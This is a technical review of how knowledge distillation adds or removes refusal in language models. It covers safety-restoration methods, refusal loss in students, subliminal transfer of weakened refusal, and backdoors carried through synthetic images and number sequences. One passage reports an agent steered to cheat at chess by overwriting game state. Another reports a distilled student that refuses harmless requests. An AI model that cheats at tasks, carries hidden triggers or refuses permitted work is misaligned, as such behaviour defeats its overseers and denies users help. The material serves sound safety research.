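With the intended tokens, SafeSteer lowered the average attack success rate on seven benchmarks from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.9% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It had less effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (5.3% to 4.1%) and almost none on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (3.8% to 3.5%). General ability changed by less than one point in all four when the models always chose the most likely token. When they sampled with more randomness, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 4.5 points on average, and its score on difficult mathematics fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

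All four models were already aligned, so these results don't show that SafeSteer can repair a weakened one. Li and colleagues note that the starting model must be able to refuse. The clinic company might get a better teacher by steering its original model, but this would be a new combination of methods. SafeSteer is in grade 4 because it uses 100 harmful prompts for training, plus 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts to find the direction.

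### Using a safety instruction instead

A written instruction can replace the refusal direction. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a frozen copy of the model a refusal instruction with each harmful prompt and a helpfulness instruction with each harmless one. The student answers without either instruction and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities on the student's own answers. In practice the method, OPSA, uses an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

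The wording of the safety instruction matters because a weak instruction gives the student little to learn. The team wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the instruction changes the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. In tests with three instructions on each of three models, a higher flip rate always led to a safer student. The rates ranged from 9% to 78%.

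OPSA's test models had learned to reason step by step and often answered harmful requests, so they were more like the clinic company's model than SafeSteer's test models were. The comparison method is *ThinkSafe*, which trains the model to imitate its own refusals. Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful answers, the rate of false refusals and the average reasoning score.

| Model | Before | *ThinkSafe* | OPSA |
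|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% / 1.7% / 51.7% | 19.0% / 14.8% / 44.3% | 15.4% / 6.4% / 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% / 0.2% / 71.4% | 13.8% / 4.6% / 67.8% | 3.9% / 11.9% / 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% / 0.8% / 84.0% | 1.1% / 8.1% / 83.3% | 1.9% / 6.2% / 86.6% |

OPSA preserved reasoning better in all three models and in two DeepSeek models. Its safety advantage was less consistent. With OPSA, Qwen3-8B gave slightly more harmful answers than with *ThinkSafe*, and Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of the harmless requests in one of the two over-refusal tests.

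OPSA was most effective against attacks that force the model to begin its answer with compliant words. These succeeded 3.8% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B trained with *ThinkSafe* and never against the version trained with OPSA, as expected if the teacher corrects the student after bad openings. Against an attacker that keeps rewriting its request in response to the model's answers, OPSA did worse than *ThinkSafe* on three of the five models. Neither kind of attack changes the chat template.

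In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the longer the student's unsafe text, the less often the instructed teacher could steer it back to a safe ending. They also found that about 8% of tokens produced 80% of the training signal, and that roughly half of that signal concerned style or other matters unrelated to safety. Their version stops the student's answers early and trains on only about 2% of tokens. The resulting model was safer and kept more reasoning ability than one trained on every token.

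A safety instruction can also make the teacher too cautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3-VL-4B teacher, a vision-language model, a written set of safety principles. The student's safety score on one benchmark rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. On another, judges preferred its answers to the original model's 64.5% of the time for safety, but only 25.0% for helpfulness. When asked about training elephants for a circus, the original model described the methods and criticised them, while the student declined to help.

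Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher, whose answers become short and cautious under the principles. Reverse KL then narrows the student's answers further, as in the earlier example where the student copied only the refusals. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain preserved most of the helpfulness but removed most of the gain in safety. They address this by training the teacher on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers before distillation. OPSA may avoid some of the problem by giving its teacher a separate instruction for harmless prompts, although the two studies also used different models and tests.

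Repeatedly training a safe model on its own answers, known as self-distillation, can make it misaligned even when every answer looks safe. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports this effect with harmless prompts that the researchers selected, using a misaligned model, as likely to cause it. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause it. The effect therefore seems unlikely to occur by accident, but checking only that the training answers are safe would not rule it out.

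### Comparing what the methods need

The table compares the methods by the data they need and by whether the tests started from a student that often gave harmful answers.

| Method | Teacher | Data | Grade | Unsafe student at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues | Original aligned model | 240 harmless prompts | 3 | Yes |
| SafeSteer | Same model with a refusal direction added | 260 harmful and 160 harmless prompts | 4 | No |
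| OPSA | Same model with a safety instruction | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | 4 | Yes |
| ROPD | Original model and fine-tuned model | At least 250 harmful and 1,250 task examples for the best results | 4, plus stored answers | Yes |
| Shang and colleagues | Separate safety-pretrained model | Safety documents and instruction datasets | Needs more than grade 4 | Not applicable: the student was a base model |

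The clinic company has both of the teachers that ROPD uses, but it lacks the harmful examples. It could use its original model to score broad, harmless requests for advice, as in the experiments by Askin and colleagues, and its medical model to score medical questions. It could then test the resulting model on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and medical exams to see whether this lower-data version restores refusal without losing medical skill.

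## How distillation loses refusal

Distillation can also make a student less safe, even when its teacher refuses reliably and the training data contain nothing harmful. The training objective compares the two models only on the training text, so the student's behaviour on other inputs can change as a side effect. Many students are aligned chat models that already refuse harmful requests, and they can lose this refusal during distillation.

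Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes the general problem. Developers usually judge a student by one main score, such as accuracy on medical questions, and call the distillation a success if that score is close to the teacher's. For any other behaviour, Wang defines the loss as

Δ = average over *x* of *d*(teacher's behaviour on *x*, student's behaviour on *x*)

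The inputs *x* are those where the behaviour matters, such as harmful requests, and *d* measures how much the two models disagree. Suppose both models answer 80% of medical questions correctly, but the teacher refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and the student refuses 60. If *d* is 1 when only one of them refuses and 0 otherwise, Δ is at least 0.38, even though the models have the same medical accuracy.

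### When the training data are refusals

Training the student on the teacher's answers to harmful prompts can make the student less safe, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 prompts from a safety dataset in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and used LoRA to train three smaller chat models to imitate its answers. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts.

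The table shows the share of unsafe answers from each student. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment with a filtered training set.

| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

When trained on all the answers, every student became less safe. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across random seeds, with averages of 19.7% and 8.6%. The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, although the model gave fewer safe answers and more incoherent or irrelevant ones. Larger students also became less safe, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of using LoRA raised its rate to 19.8%, so LoRA was not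 the main cause.

Some of the increase in unsafe answers reflects better fluency. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant, and so did not count as unsafe. Training reduced the share of these answers, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much. Fluency is a less likely explanation for Gemma, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.9% to 16.9% in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the group of languages with the most training text.

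Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may reinforce one another:

- **Borderline answers.** Instead of simply declining, o1-mini often discussed a sensitive subject while leaving out anything harmful. It might cover a controversial historical event, for example, or steer a role play away from danger. A model used as a judge classed 33.1% of the answers as borderline and 57.2% as simple refusals.
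- **Amplified weaknesses.** The student may exaggerate the teacher's own occasional mistakes.
- **Catastrophic forgetting.** Training on a narrow task can overwrite what a network learned earlier. In line with this, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70.4% to 62.6% in Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% in Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% in Qwen.

The best-supported explanation is that the borderline answers cause the loss. When the team trained only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma became less safe by less than half as much as it had with the borderline answers included. A student could easily learn from borderline answers to give long, cooperative replies to dangerous-sounding prompts without learning how o1-mini decides what to leave out.

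The filter also removed the remaining tenth of the answers, which the judge had put in neither group and which could include o1-mini's mistakes. In total, it cut the training set by about two fifths. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of borderline answers from the effects of the teacher's mistakes or shorter training. Mathematics accuracy stayed about as low as before, so the borderline answers do not explain that loss. The tests did not measure over-refusal, a likely side effect of training only on refusals.

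The students saw thousands of dangerous prompts with answers from a much safer model, so a shortage of safety data can't explain these results. The form of the answers also matters. A student that imitates the safe completions described in the first section, which offer harmless guidance instead of a refusal, could make the same mistake. If the clinic company has its original chat model write safety examples, short and unambiguous refusals may be safer, provided that the company adds harmless requests near the boundary to limit over-refusal.

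### Everyday data and the chat template

Most distillation uses ordinary tasks instead of harmful prompts. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied how much refusal survives this kind of training. They paired a larger and a smaller aligned chat model from each of three families and distilled the larger into the smaller on the everyday instructions in Dolly. The objective was

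0.5 × imitation of Dolly's answers + 0.5 × forward KL from the teacher

The team trained two versions of each student, one on examples wrapped in the model's chat template and the other on plain text. The team then ran all the safety tests in the chat template, as in normal use. Each cell gives the attack success rate before distillation, after distillation in plain text, and after distillation in the chat template.

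| Teacher and student | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 27.4% / 30.9% | 12.2% / 29.8% / 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 19.2% / 51.4% | 11.6% / 14.3% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% / 34.9% / 41.0% | 17.7% / 17.8% / 30.8% |

In every comparison, distillation in the chat template did more damage than distillation in plain text. The aligned teacher gave little protection. Fine-tuning the students on Dolly in the chat template without a teacher gave SORRY-Bench rates of 28.7%, 53.2% and 41.7%, close to those of the distilled students. On HarmBench, the Llama and Gemma students were less safe with a teacher than without one. The teacher scored only everyday instructions, so the students had few examples of refusal to learn from.

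To look for the cause, Budathoki and colleagues computed each student's refusal direction before and after distillation. With both directions scaled to length 1, they measured

similarity = *r*_after · *r*_before

gap = average of *h* · *r* on harmful prompts − average of *h* · *r* on harmless prompts

where *h* is the model's activation and *r* is its current refusal direction. A similarity of 1 means that the direction has not moved, and a large gap means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt well along it.

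The similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99 after distillation in plain text, but after distillation in the chat template it was 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. Distillation in the template reduced the gap in Gemma from 369 to 176, while distillation in plain text reduced it only to 356. In Qwen, the gap fell from 118 to 83 with the template and to 111 in plain text.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse partly in response to the markers between the user's turn and the model's. Training on thousands of helpful answers that follow these markers could weaken the association. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that benign fine-tuning weakens the signal of harm at the last template token, just before the answer.

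The geometry does not fully explain the loss of refusal. In the Llama student distilled in plain text, the refusal direction barely moved and the gap did not shrink, yet the HarmBench rate more than doubled. The harmless prompts used to compute the direction also came from Dolly, so some of the measured change may simply reflect training on that dataset.

The team also gave the template to only one of the two models at a time. On HarmBench, the Llama student's rate was 11.4% when only the teacher used the template, 13.4% when only the student did, and 39.8% when both did. Gemma's rates on SORRY-Bench were 16.9%, 18.3% and 51.4%. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but it had a small effect on its own. Most of the damage appeared when both models used the same format. For Llama, this includes the case where both used plain text. This comparison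 includes only safety scores, so the students with mismatched formats may have had lower rates because they learned less from the teacher overall.

Plain text is an imperfect remedy because students trained on it improved less at following instructions. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text and to 30.2 with the template. Using the template for half of the examples recovered most of that improvement, but Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was then 38.9%. The same mixture worked better for Llama, whose attack success rate on HarmBench was 23.1%, lower than with either format alone.

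The other drawback is that some of the damage moves to the format used in training. When Gemma received harmful requests in plain text, its HarmBench rate was 17.8% before distillation, 27.6% after distillation in the chat template and 34.8% after distillation in plain text. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce the chat template, but if it publishes the weights, users can leave the template out.

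### A model that keeps teaching itself

The teacher can also change during training. In recursive self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has some extra information, and the updated model then becomes the next teacher. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* tests this with a short, harmless cue as the extra information. Each step works as follows:

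1. The teacher, which is the current model, sees a prompt together with a cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".
2. The student, which is the same model without the cue, learns to match the teacher's probabilities.
3. The updated model takes both roles in the next step.

The main experiments used 20 harmful prompts, unlike the runs on harmless prompts described earlier. The starting models refused or safely answered all 20. In the off-policy version, training with "Excellent" raised compliance on SORRY-Bench from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% in Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. In the on-policy version, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%.

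The change was fast in the off-policy runs. Qwen3 reached its reported level of harmful behaviour after six passes over the 20 prompts (120 updates), and Phi-4 after four passes (80 updates). The on-policy runs took 50 passes for Qwen3 and 30 for Phi-4. The reported results are close to worst cases, because the researchers chose the pass with the most harmful behaviour on validation questions, excluding models that had begun to write nonsense. Scores on school mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

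A small effect of the cue could build up over repeated rounds of distillation. Suppose the odds that a model refuses are 99 to 1, and the cue multiplies them by 0.6. If the student copies the teacher fully, it refuses 98.3% of the time after one round, which would be hard to notice. But if the student becomes the next teacher, the cue lowers the odds again. Refusal falls to 89% after five rounds, 37% after ten and 4% after fifteen. With a frozen teacher, it would stay at 98.3%.

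The researchers suggest a similar explanation. They found that the models drifted furthest from their starting probabilities in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually either refuses or begins to comply. However, they had chosen cues that initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so it is unclear why the models drifted towards compliance.

Changing the training had these effects:

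- **Freezing the teacher** prevented the rise. So did ordinary fine-tuning on the first teacher's 20 safe answers, which even lowered compliance slightly.
- **A refusal cue**, "Do not help with my request", kept harmful behaviour at about its original level or reduced it.
- **Replacing 15 of the 20 harmful prompts with random harmless ones** helped unevenly. Off-policy compliance still reached 72% in Qwen3 and 90% in Phi-4. On-policy compliance fell to 14% in Qwen3 but rose to 75% in Phi-4.
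- **Using only the harmless prompts that seemed least likely to cause misalignment**, according to a score based on gradients, worked for Qwen3. Phi-4's compliance still rose from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy.

The gradient score could not identify a safe set for Phi-4, which weakens the earlier claim that harmless prompts are unlikely to cause the effect by accident. Larger models were also more vulnerable. In the off-policy runs with "Excellent", Qwen3 0.6B became slightly safer, while compliance in Qwen3 32B rose by 64 points.

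The extra information doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In another experiment, a simulated user, instructed to accept refusals, praised Qwen3's answers or said how it liked explanations presented. Compliance still rose to as much as 64%. This matters for companies that repeatedly retrain a model on user feedback. OPSA, the self-distillation method described in the previous section, should avoid this particular failure because it keeps its teacher frozen.

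### Three ways to lose refusal

A student may lose refusal that it already had. In the template study, training on helpful answers to everyday instructions weakened existing refusal. The self-distilled models also lost refusal, even though they trained on their own refusals, because their teacher drifted along with them.

A student may also copy the wording of safe answers without learning the decision behind them. The borderline answers in the multilingual study are the best example. The student is trained on the right prompts and has a safe teacher, but the teacher's answers do not show which features of a request led it to withhold help.

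Finally, the student's training data may contain no prompts that call for refusal. One stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, used reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that its developers document no such safety training for the smaller models distilled from it. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that direct requests for harmful content succeeded 27.1% of the time on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model and 51.4% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter one. It attributes these rates to a lack of safety examples in the distillation data.

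Both students were considerably less safe than the mathematics models they started from, so missing inputs can't be the whole explanation. Training must also have removed some safety. Training without safety examples can therefore cause a student to lose its ability to refuse or fail to gain one, depending on whether it could refuse to begin with.

The effect of distillation can vary widely among other students of DeepSeek-R1. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), an attack that adds a suffix to the prompt succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% afterwards. A student built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B became more resistant to the same attack, and some others barely changed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) finds that results also vary by type of harm. On benign prompts, distilled reasoning models gave toxic output about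 as often as ordinary chat models (20.3% versus 17.7%), but stereotyped output more than twice as often (10.5% versus 4.9%). They leaked private information much less often (49.7% versus 96.5% in one test).

### Telling the causes apart

A refusal rate alone does not identify the cause. The table lists a test for each one.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The student lost its own refusal | Apply a probe fitted before distillation | Harm is still readable at the end of the request, but the signal is weaker just before the answer |
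| It copied wording without the decision | Use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording | Refusal depends on the phrasing more than on the harm |
| It never met the relevant inputs | Add the teacher's refusals for one missing kind of request | Refusal improves mainly for that kind |

The frozen probe in the first row comes from Cao and colleagues, who applied it after ordinary fine-tuning. None of the three distillation studies above used it. Budathoki and colleagues came closest, but they did not compare the end of the request with the end of the template.

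Any training on answers changes the activations just before the answer, so measurements taken there need a control. Cao and colleagues used a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm. This probe lost 28% of its separation in models that had kept their refusal and 42% in those whose refusal had weakened. The difference between the two groups was much larger for the harm probe, so it tracked refusal more closely.

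The probe could also detect a loss of refusal early in training. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the signal before the answer had fallen to half its original strength after 25 of 200 training steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen by 9 points, and it had risen by 22 by the end of training. The clinic company could run the probe during distillation without generating or judging any answers, but would need harmful and harmless prompts to fit it.

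Quick recovery is another sign that a model has kept its knowledge of harm. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, weakened the refusal of Llama and Qwen models with 100 benign examples. Ten safety examples then cut the attack success rate to 0%. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another that had received more safety training.

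However, a model that was never trained to refuse might also learn to do so from ten examples if it already recognised harm, and starting a response with an apology makes refusal more likely in almost any model. A base model could be given the same examples and opening for comparison. If the base model began refusing just as readily, the student's quick recovery would not show that it had once learned to refuse and then lost the ability.

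Guo and colleagues also replaced the weakened model's final-layer activation with the aligned model's, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. They take this as evidence that the final layer controls the switch from refusal to compliance. But that activation feeds almost directly into the next-token probabilities, so replacing it comes close to replacing the first word of the answer, and the damage could have begun in earlier layers.

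Their results also suggest testing students late in training, because a student trained with LoRA could pass an early test and still lose much of its refusal later. With LoRA, the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. With full fine-tuning, the rates were 75.4% and 71.2%.

### Matching probabilities or copying text

Zhang and colleagues had expected the teacher's full probabilities to transfer refusal better than its text, but OpenAI does not release them for o1-mini. They cite *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026 that compared the two approaches. They report that both could make students less safe, and that matching probabilities caused 50% more degradation, but do not say whether the 50% is relative or in percentage points. The submission links the loss of safety to students' greater uncertainty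 on safety tests and to drift in the meaning of their answers.

Other comparisons change more than the training signal. In the template study, adding the teacher's probabilities to ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly text made Llama and Gemma less safe on HarmBench but had little effect on Qwen. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that students of a deliberately compromised teacher picked up somewhat more of the bad behaviour from probabilities than from text.

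Fu and colleagues found that when the teacher had a safety instruction, matching its probabilities worked better than imitating whole answers. Across five models, OPSA, which matches probabilities, had a combined safety score averaging 4 points higher than that of *ThinkSafe*, which imitates answers. But OPSA also trains on text that the student writes, which may account for some of the gain. Shang and colleagues matched a safe teacher's probabilities on the teacher's own text, and the student's refusal lasted no longer than it did with the usual safety training.

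These results could be compatible if training on the teacher's probabilities mainly transfers more of whatever the teacher does on the training prompts. That would include refusal on harmful requests, but on everyday instructions it would mostly be helpfulness, which could weaken the student's own refusal faster. Researchers could test this by keeping the teacher, the student and the teacher's answers the same, and changing only whether the loss uses the chosen token or the full distribution. They would need to run the comparison separately on harmful and everyday prompts.

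## Leakage of weakened refusal and hidden behaviour

The repairs so far have depended on a teacher that refuses reliably. Suppose the clinic company instead uses its medical model to write training data for the next version of its assistant, and trains that version from the original chat model. The medical model now refuses less reliably, perhaps without anyone noticing, but its answers to ordinary questions look harmless. If an aligned teacher can restore good behaviour through harmless text, a compromised one might pass on bad behaviour the same way.

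### Weakened refusal in harmless answers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's lost refusal reaches its student. They weakened refusal to five different degrees in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had the weakened and unmodified versions answer the same 1,000 harmless prompts. After discarding repetitive and broken answers, they used LoRA to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same chat model on each version's answers. For each model, the student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers was the control. GPT-4.1 then judged every teacher's and student's answers to 100 harmful prompts.

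Fine-tuning on harmless answers can weaken refusal even when the teacher is sound, so the team compared each student with the control student:

transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

The most weakened Qwen2.5 teacher had an attack success rate of 92%, up from 4% for the original model. Its student had a rate of 60%, compared with 6% for the control student. The ratio of the student's increase to the teacher's is therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54/88, or 0.61.

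The table gives the attack success rates of teacher and student, followed by the transfer ratio.

| Degree of weakening | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% / 2% | 4% / 6% |
| 1 | 4% / 3% / 0.33 | 5% / 7% / 1.00 |
| 2 | 14% / 1% / −0.08 | 23% / 12% / 0.32 |
| 3 | 45% / 5% / 0.07 | 59% / 25% / 0.35 |
| 4 | 94% / 25% / 0.25 | 83% / 41% / 0.44 |
| 5 | 97% / 33% / 0.32 | 92% / 60% / 0.61 |

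The degree 1 ratios mean little, because the teachers had barely changed and each student differed from its control by a single prompt. From degree 2 onwards, the Qwen2.5 students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. With Llama-2, by contrast, a teacher that gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests produced a student that did so for only 5%, but when the teacher reached 94%, the student rose to 25%. That increase is too large to be chance, since the student's 95% confidence interval (17.5% to 34.3%) lies entirely above the control student's (0.6% to 7.0%). At degree 5, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's test answers were incoherent, so the ratio of 0.25 at degree 4 is more trustworthy than the 0.32 at degree 5.

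König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 has stronger alignment, which resists the teacher's influence up to a point. They argue that a weak signal in the mildly weakened teachers' answers can't fully explain this threshold, because Qwen2.5 picked up the behaviour at the same settings. This argument is not convincing, because the same setting may change the two models' text by different amounts. The study covers only one model per family, so the cause of the threshold remains unclear.

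It is also uncertain how hidden the signal was. The prompts were harmless, but the team did not check whether the weakened teachers' answers looked different, for example by containing fewer warnings. A student could learn from such differences in the ordinary way. The study also had no control teacher disturbed just as strongly in a random direction unrelated to refusal, so any disturbance of that size might produce text that erodes a student's refusal. In addition, the team used only one automated judge, only 7-billion-parameter models, and only one round of distillation. Still, partial transfer fits the results of Askin and colleagues, whose misaligned teachers also passed on only part of their behaviour.

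### Backdoors in synthesized images

A teacher can also pass every ordinary test and still have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small pattern in one corner of the image that makes the model output the class an attacker chose.

Researchers studied how backdoors spread through data-free distillation well before the work on language models. In 2023, Hong and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with different backdoors and distilled each one into a smaller student. Distillation on 10,000 clean, real images did not pass the backdoors on. With three methods that used synthesized or unrelated images, the trigger worked on more than 90% of test images in three to eight of the ten students, depending on the method.

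Two of these methods create images on which the teacher and student disagree as much as possible. The trigger strongly affects the teacher but has no effect on a clean student, so a search for disagreement can recreate something like it. Selecting requests on which the company's two models disagree, as suggested earlier, would carry the same risk.

The third method used patches cut from a single large picture, which contained no triggers. Two backdoors tested with this method still worked in the student, on 99.6% and 100% of triggered images. The teacher's output probabilities on ordinary pictures must therefore have carried the backdoors. With one of the synthesis methods, however, backdoors whose triggers were spread faintly across the whole image mostly failed to transfer.

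Hong and colleagues proposed a defence with one part for each route:

- **Screening the inputs.** They shuffle the internal channels in the teacher's last few layers. This usually ruins the prediction for a normal image, which depends on many channels, but a trigger relies on only a few and often survives. If the shuffled teacher still predicts the same class, the method treats the image as suspicious and avoids generating it or gives it less weight.
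- **Cleaning the student.** Late in training, they search for one small pattern that changes the student's predictions on as many images as possible. They then train the student to ignore that pattern.

For a grid-shaped trigger, the defence lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 0.7%, while the student's accuracy on normal images fell from 71.9% to 68.3%. For a watermark trigger, the success rate fell from 93.9% to 22.5% and accuracy from 82.7% to 78.2%. The watermark still worked on 57.0% of images with screening alone and on 44.1% with cleaning alone. When the students learned from picture patches, stopping the watermark lowered accuracy by 20 points. In the one case the team timed, the defence added about 3% to the running time.

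This defence does not require knowing the trigger. But it relies on adjusting images gradually, so it would need substantial changes to work on a language model.

### Triggers and skills in number sequences

Early work on subliminal learning mostly involved simple traits such as a favourite animal. In October 2026, *Beyond Owls* reported that language models can also pass on backdoors and learned skills through unrelated text.

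The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt mentioned a female name and in English otherwise. These teachers used French on 95.5% of prompts with the female names from their training and never on prompts without a female name. Each teacher then continued lists of numbers, which contained neither names nor French, and a student, a fresh copy of the original model, trained on about 90,000 of the results. The students learned to match their teachers' probabilities only for tokens that could appear in a list of numbers.

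On average, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with those female names and never on other prompts, a transfer ratio of about 0.25. The rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% between runs. The rate was 20.2% for female names that were not in the teachers' training, so the students had learned something more general than a list of names.

Training on the numbers without the teacher's probabilities also transferred the backdoor but took far more data. With 4.5 million sequences, another student reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

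Answering in French is harmless, but a backdoor could also switch off a model's refusal when a certain phrase appears. A student that inherited such a backdoor might still refuse every harmful request in a standard test, just as these students never used French without the trigger. The researchers did not test this kind of backdoor.

They did test a harmful tendency in an agent, a model that acts over many steps. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, steered to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the state of the game. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unmodified teacher, or from teachers steered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. The study of weakened refusal lacked controls of this kind.

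Skills transferred too, although less completely. In the earlier letter-counting experiment, accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8% in the best student, while its teacher reached 95.2%. A harder task was to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, which no model could have seen before. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's output, and the student's explained 38%. A linear formula explained 27%, so the student had learned at least some of the network's nonlinear behaviour. It did so only when trained to match the teacher's probabilities. When trained on sampled text instead, it learned the answer format but nothing useful about the network.

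These results suggest that subliminal learning can pass more to a student than a single steering vector can hold, which might include the conditions under which a model refuses. A single vector trained directly on the network task did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. On inputs that fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%. The strength of transfer depended heavily on the training set-up, and several of the best results came from applying LoRA only to the attention layers, which is not standard practice.

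### Traits in a judge's scores

In all these experiments, the student imitated something the teacher produced. In reinforcement learning, the student has much less to copy because it writes its own answers and a judge, often another language model, gives each one a single score. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a judge's hidden preferences can pass to the student through those scores.

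They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method in which the student makes several attempts at each prompt, in this case eight. The method converts each attempt's score *rᵢ* into an advantage:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding the same amount to all eight scores doesn't change the advantages, so the judge influences the student only through the differences between its scores.

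The student wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the same base model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log-probability it gave that list. A second student started from the same weights and learned from a judge that preferred a different animal. Kim and Choi compared how far each student had moved towards its judge's animal.

They tried 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and animal pair, two of which failed a check on the lists before training. The preference transferred in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, a limit on the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. In a typical successful case, the odds of one animal's name over the other's differed between the two students by only about 7%. This rarely changed the animal that a student named.

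To check that the scores carried the preference, Kim and Choi scored every attempt with both judges and trained on the average, which removes the difference between them. The preference no longer transferred in the two combinations they tested, although the students changed as much overall as before.

They also tried judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, four of twelve combinations had moved toward the kind of answer the judge favoured and two had moved away from it. The choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most about one percentage point.

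The students had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the tests did not cover refusal. The scores were log-probabilities, whereas most judges rate an answer against written criteria. A log-probability contains much more detail than a rating from 1 to 10, so transfer through ordinary ratings could be weaker. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer in any combination with a larger judge or one from another model family. These judges' preferences still showed in the scores, but the judges favoured different lists from those that would have changed the student.

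### Defences that do not name the trait

A company that suspects its teacher of hidden behaviour may not know what to look for. For this case, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes liminal training, which keeps the student close to its starting behaviour early in training. It adds a penalty to ordinary imitation, equal to *λ* times the forward KL with the original student in the teacher's place. The strength *λ* is 1 during the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to 0.5 by the end of the second and 0 by the end of the third.

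The team tested five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using teachers that preferred certain animals. When the students trained on mathematics solutions, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.32 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.85 with the penalty. Mathematics accuracy improved by an average of 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with the penalty, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 7.3 points less with the penalty than without it.

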